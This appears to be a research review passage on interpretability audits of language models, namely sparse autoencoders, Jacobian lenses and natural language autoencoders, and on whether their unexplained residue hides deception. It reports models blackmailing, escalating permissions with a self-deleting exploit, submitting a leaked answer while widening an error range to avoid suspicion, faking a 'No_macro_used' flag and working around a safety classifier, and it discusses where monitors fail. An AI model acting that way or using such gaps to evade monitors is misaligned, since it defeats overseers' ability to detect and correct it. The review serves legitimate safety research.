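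The pattern was weaker in a second test, which used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Training had lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 word vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement survived. The researchers suggest that the surviving improvement depended on words missing from their list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture. It is therefore unclear where most of the computation behind this kind of honest behaviour took place.

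### Noisy directions and missing relations

A failed edit doesn't prove that a computation happens outside the J-space, because the J-lens is imprecise. It has no single vector for "prompt injection", and it shows "blackmail" only as "black". Some of its readings make no sense, including almost all of those from about the first third of the layers.

Some of what Gurnee and colleagues assigned to the remainder probably belongs in the readable part, because better lenses find content that the J-lens misses. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a version that blocks some sources of error when computing the derivatives. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all of the models tested, removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on multi-step questions more than removing J-lens directions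 did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found another problem, which is that token positions with very noisy derivatives distort the average. They grouped similar activations, fitted a separate Jacobian to each group and gave little weight to the groups that produced poor readings. The resulting lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

Smaller models may not have the same structure, or the J-Lens may not find it. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-Lens did worse than the simpler logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to the activation. The author fitted the J-Lens on 30 text sequences, then on 150, and got much the same result.

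Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the concepts relate. "The user is deceiving the assistant" and "the assistant is deceiving the user" contain the same concepts, but only the second describes a misbehaving model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-space directions determine who does what. Editing them had no effect on how the models assigned the roles, although steering along the same directions slightly changed what two of the three models said about them. The paper concludes that a monitor based on the lens would show what a model is inclined to report about the roles, but might miss the assignment the model uses. That assignment must be represented somewhere, and these experiments don't show whether an SAE would capture it.

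### Edits that involve the SAE's error

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, from June 2026, found that behaviour suppressed through SAE features could be restored, mainly through the reconstruction error. This shows that the error can carry a behaviour, but it is not evidence that models use the error that way without intervention.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing what a model does use, because it swapped differences between the model's own activations. It measured how often the model gave a response that the study counts as acceptance. Swapping only the J-space component left the acceptance rate at 45–47%, with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors allowed. Swapping only the remainder reduced the rate to zero, as the full swap did, while a random change of the same size as the remainder swap never reduced it below 28%. This is the opposite of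 the pattern in the multi-step questions, and it shows that a decision can depend on a specific direction outside the J-space.

The researchers also used an SAE to split the same difference into the part it reconstructed and the part it left unexplained. Swapping one part reduced acceptance to 11.7%, and swapping the other reduced it to 6.7%. Either part was enough to change most of the model's decisions, so a dictionary audit could have missed some of the signal without missing all of it. The task did not involve deception or a hidden goal, so the experiment can't show how such states would divide between the two parts.

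Researchers could adapt the blackmail experiment to test the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and its error e separately. The strength of the "fake" direction is the sum of a contribution from x̂ and one from e. They could remove only the contribution from x̂ in one set of runs and only the contribution from e in another, with random edits of the same size as a control. If blackmail appeared mainly when they removed the contribution from e, the dictionary would have left out the part of the model's evaluation awareness that was restraining blackmail.

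## Audits of released models and what a clean result justifies

Developers have started to use these tools on models they are about to release. Auditors can't check their findings against a known answer, as they can with a model organism, so they need other evidence. Anthropic carried out the audits below on its own models.

### Suspicion of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For its 2025 audit, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then looked for the latents whose average activation changed most between an early snapshot and the final model.

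Four of the latents that rose on the misalignment tests might reflect a suspicion of being tested. Their labels were fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. In the honeypot scenarios, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the rise there couldn't come from the model writing that it was in a test. The latents barely changed on ordinary documents.

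To find out whether this suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Ten were SAE latents. The other four were differences between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one about an assistant undergoing testing and one about an assistant having a conversation. Without suppression, the model called the honeypots a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved on none of the 100 prompts. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention a test less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of prompts, though the rate was 0–5% for most directions. Suppressing ten random latents reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any suppression.

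Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts but stayed at zero on the financial-crime prompts.

The dictionary found a state that matters to auditors and influences the model, but it accounted for only part of the behaviour. In a further test on an earlier snapshot, the researchers collected ten answers to each honeypot prompt. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Some of the remaining variation must come from random sampling. Other latents or the unexplained residue could account for the rest, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

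The search that found no latents for deception or secrecy looked only for changes between two snapshots, so it would have missed a deception latent that was already strong in the early one. How much a latent changes is also an uncertain guide to its importance. In its later work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to find a clear correlation between how much a latent's strength had shifted during post-training and how much steering with it affected behaviour.

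Another method used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit needs no dictionary. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models by combining their logits, the scores they give to every possible next token:

amplified = final + α(final − earlier)

With α = 0 this is the final model, and a higher α amplifies its differences from the earlier one. With α = 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, the amplified version objected that one scenario seemed designed to pressure it, while Sonnet 4.5 had taken the scenario at face value. Since the method uses only the outputs, it can reveal a suspicion wherever the model stores it, as long as the suspicion affects the next-token scores.

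### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic used SAE latents to monitor Mythos Preview during training. An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. The researchers sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which one of these latents had a maximum activation above the 99th percentile of a reference set. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which Mythos Preview was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

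This caught real misbehaviour. A "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work. Latents for snooping and for bypassing security fired when the model was told to work in a web browser but found a way to run shell commands instead.

In rare cases, early versions of the model also covered up what they had done. One version gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and designed the exploit to delete itself afterwards. Latents for strategic manipulation and concealment fired as it did so. In another case, the model saw the answer to its task, which it had been told not to look up, because a search query was too broad. It submitted the leaked number and widened the error range so that the result would not look suspicious. Latents for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired during this episode.

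These are the best examples so far of a dictionary tracking a model's own concealment and not just text about concealment. They count against the idea that deception usually sits in the residue. But they were easy cases. The model called its own exploit "sneaky" and wrote out its reasoning about the error range, so the latents confirmed what a careful reader could already see. The monitoring also flags only transcripts in which a chosen latent fires, so it can't show how much the latents miss.

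In the leaked-answer case, no worrying latents were active when the model wrote the overly broad query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was an accident. It probably was, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time. But this audit would have had the same result if an intention to find the answer had been in the reconstruction error.

Some active latents were also easy to misread. In one case, the model planned a workaround after a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting. Latents for secrecy and evasion fired, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked bypassing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

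Steering could also mislead an auditor. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials. Strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model stopped and refused. Weakening the latent also reduced it, because the idea never came up. An auditor who only tried strengthening the latent might have concluded that it protected against the behaviour.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had found, but never used the latents' activation strengths as a training signal. This matters because a model trained to keep a deception latent inactive might learn to stop deceiving, or it might learn to represent the deception in a form the latent doesn't detect, including one that stays in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

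### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that describes activations in words is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026. It has two halves, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

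‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both halves on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. The NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% after the second.

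An NLA therefore leaves an unexplained remainder too, and it isn't obviously smaller than a dictionary's. Unlike a dictionary, an NLA writes sentences, which can freely combine concepts, including those too rare to have a latent, and state how they relate. It may also capture information that isn't stored linearly. So it probably misses different things from a dictionary, though how much the two remainders overlap is an open question.

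The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation. Given a text about Korean history, the verbalizer may name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were correct more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thinking an auditor is trying to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The accuracy checks covered only claims about the text the model was reading, which are the ones people can verify, so they don't settle either problem.

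The researchers therefore used other methods to check what the NLA suggested about Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of this model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples.

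In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which uses sparse dictionary features, then confirmed this hypothesis.

In a third check, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. The setting is fragile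 because small changes to the prompt altered how the model responded to the reward.

Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the NLA's readings changed when the belief should. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the readings in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged.

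On the blackmail scenario, though, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention it. A clean NLA reading doesn't prove that awareness is absent either.

### What other tools found beyond the dictionary

The clearest case in a released model is the one described at the beginning, in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file and the verbalizer, but not the SAE, indicated awareness of a grader. The verbalizer gave similar signs in another training episode, in which the model used a forbidden macro and then set a variable it had named "No_macro_used" to true. Its output described this as a trick to mislead a checker, although the model had written nothing about grading.

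For the reasons given earlier, it is unclear whether this awareness was in the dictionary's error. The verbalizer may also have confabulated it, though the number of tokens involved makes that less likely. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by training probes on the reconstruction and the error from these transcripts, with other training episodes as controls.

In the second case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model from the hidden-objective game, which had a planted goal. That model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. The researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

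Agents with the NLA could succeed even when they couldn't search the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help agents, whatever other tools the agents had. For example, the SAEs had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that linked the odd behaviours.

This looks like a safety-relevant concept that the dictionary missed, but it is only moderate evidence about the residue. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already encoded the Oxford study and it may have supplied the connection itself. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an SAE helped when its training text included the invented documents, which suggests that the concept was too rare in the generic text and that better-chosen text would bring it into the dictionary. The layer also matters, since an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned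 specific biases but not the reward model.

Other audits show how often models recognise tests or graders without writing that they do, but not whether a dictionary would have missed this awareness. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer to the token just before each reply. About 7.6% of the replies showed evaluation awareness, mostly unwritten, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, unwritten awareness appeared in seven of about 2,700 replies. A linear probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so even methods that don't use a dictionary differ on what the model recognises.

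The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also released a card that month for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to grader-hacking carried hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% involved actively exploiting it. The model almost never wrote this down. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code.

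### Why two research teams changed course

Two of the teams that did much to develop sparse dictionaries have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer models, but would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress by results on concrete tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

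The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives mixed evidence that simple steering does better than complex methods, although Nanda (2025) used it as an example of this in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In the audit's multi-turn scenarios, two directions stood out because suppressing either one increased several kinds of misbehaviour. One was a simple difference between two prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content.

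A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained the Anthropic team's own shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but over the past year it had turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why.

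Another reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team now puts more weight on monitoring misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' written reasoning.

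Neither change is direct evidence about the residue, since a team can give up on complete explanations because they are slow or because simpler tools work as well. But gaps in a dictionary matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If a model has to write out a plan, a reader may catch what the dictionary misses, as happened with the "sneaky" exploit. Otherwise, the activations are the only place to look before the model acts.

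### How much a clean audit should reassure

A calculation shows how much the unexplained residue matters to someone acting on a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Assume the audit detects 80% of hidden goals in sparse features and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without a hidden goal. Assume also that a share q of hidden goals is in the residue, and that the audit flags models with these goals no more often than models without a hidden goal.

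All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured q. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | clean) = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.7q) / [0.1 × (0.2 + 0.7q) + 0.9 × 0.9]

Among 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal. Of the other 900, 810 get a clean result. The table shows how many of the 100 also get one.

| Share q in the residue | Goals missed in sparse features | Goals missed in the residue | Chance of a goal after a clean result |
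|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 10% |

If q is 1, a clean result leaves the chance of a hidden goal at 10%. Even when q is only 0.2, the residue accounts for more than half of the missed goals. Whatever the starting estimate, a clean result divides the odds of a hidden goal by 4.5 when q is 0, by about 2.6 when q is 0.2, and by about 1.6 when q is 0.5.

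The 80% detection rate is probably too high. In AuditBench, even the best tools led the agent to the planted behaviour in fewer than 60% of runs, and SAEs were not among the best. If an audit detected only half of the goals in sparse features, a clean result would leave a 5.8% chance of a hidden goal even if no goals were in the residue. Wrong labels and missed clues can weaken a clean result as much as a fairly large q.

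These two problems need different remedies. Suppose q is 0.5 and auditors get so good at reading dictionaries that they never miss a goal in the sparse features. The chance of a hidden goal after a clean result falls only from 6.4% to 5.3%. Suppose instead that they keep the original audit and add a second tool that catches half of all hidden goals, wherever they are, with the same 10% false-alarm rate. If both results are clean, the chance is 3.6%. This assumes the tools' errors are independent, which is optimistic because both could miss a goal that is faint or rarely active.

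### Checks on the residue

Better dictionaries could lower q, for example by training on the kind of transcripts being audited or by averaging over whole turns. Most of the checks below instead show whether what the dictionary leaves unexplained matters in a particular audit.

The easiest check is to report the size of the reconstruction error on the audited transcripts. An average over ordinary text isn't enough, as the scrambled malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline could be adapted to flag any transcript whose error is above the 99th percentile of a reference set. A clean result on a flagged transcript deserves less trust, although a large error doesn't mean that anything is hidden, since unusual text also produces one. A normal-sized error is only weak reassurance, because a faint signal adds very little to it.

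A probe trained only on the error, as described in the discussion of probes, is more specific. Developers already have much of the material needed to train one. Anthropic's pipeline uses contrasting texts to choose latents for deception or evaluation awareness, and the same texts could train probes on the error. Developers could then run these probes on the same training transcripts. The examples would need to include cases in which the model itself deceives someone, not only texts about deception.

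Flagging transcripts by a latent's maximum activation works for brief thoughts but not for dense latents, which reach high values in almost any long transcript. If a hidden goal raised a dense latent's activation slightly on every token, its maximum might look normal even though its average had clearly shifted. An auditor could instead take every latent that is dense on the audited text, compare its average activation there with its average on matched harmless transcripts, and then search the subspace these latents span for directions that differ. Publishing firing frequencies alongside labels would let outsiders see which latents remain unexplained.

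An NLA is the most developed second tool that doesn't rely on sparse features, but it takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents' transcripts are often longer, so auditors have to sample tokens. If they choose the tokens where a latent fired, the second tool will miss what the dictionary missed. Random tokens, or tokens where the dictionary's error is unusually large, would be better. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute to run, and the improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey still needs only one linear map per layer, but it reads out only content tied to single words.

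### What a certificate would cover

A mathematical guarantee that a dictionary keeps what matters would be better than any of these checks. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a guarantee of a narrower kind. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and use the altered model to put an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss:

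R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's expected loss on new text. R(h) is the loss of the altered model when it is restricted to latents that appeared in a separate calibration sample. ε is the average size of the change in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the chance that a new text needs a latent from outside that sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. The certificate estimates these quantities from test data and adds a margin for sampling error.

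The limit counts as informative if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal achieved this for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and in the Llama model later layers were easier to certify. But this is a weak standard, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of about 17 bits per token, far above that of any working language model. The sampling margin can also be large. If Δ is 20 bits, 10,000 test sequences at 95% confidence add about 0.9 bits per token, far more than a rare lie would change the average loss.

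The certificate also assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the text it is meant to cover, and that the model and the SAE were fixed beforehand. A certificate computed on web pages would not cover an agent's transcripts, especially not those in which the model behaves differently because of signs that it is being tested. The certificate concerns only predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not assess whether individual latents are interpretable or play the causal role their labels suggest, so a dictionary could pass even if every latent had a misleading label.

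Two of the measured quantities could still help an auditor examine single transcripts, though without the guarantee. If the loss changes much more on a suspect transcript than on harmless ones, the model's predictions there depend unusually heavily on the error. If a transcript needs many latents from outside the calibration sample, it is unlike the text on which people have tested the dictionary, so the dictionary's labels are less trustworthy there.
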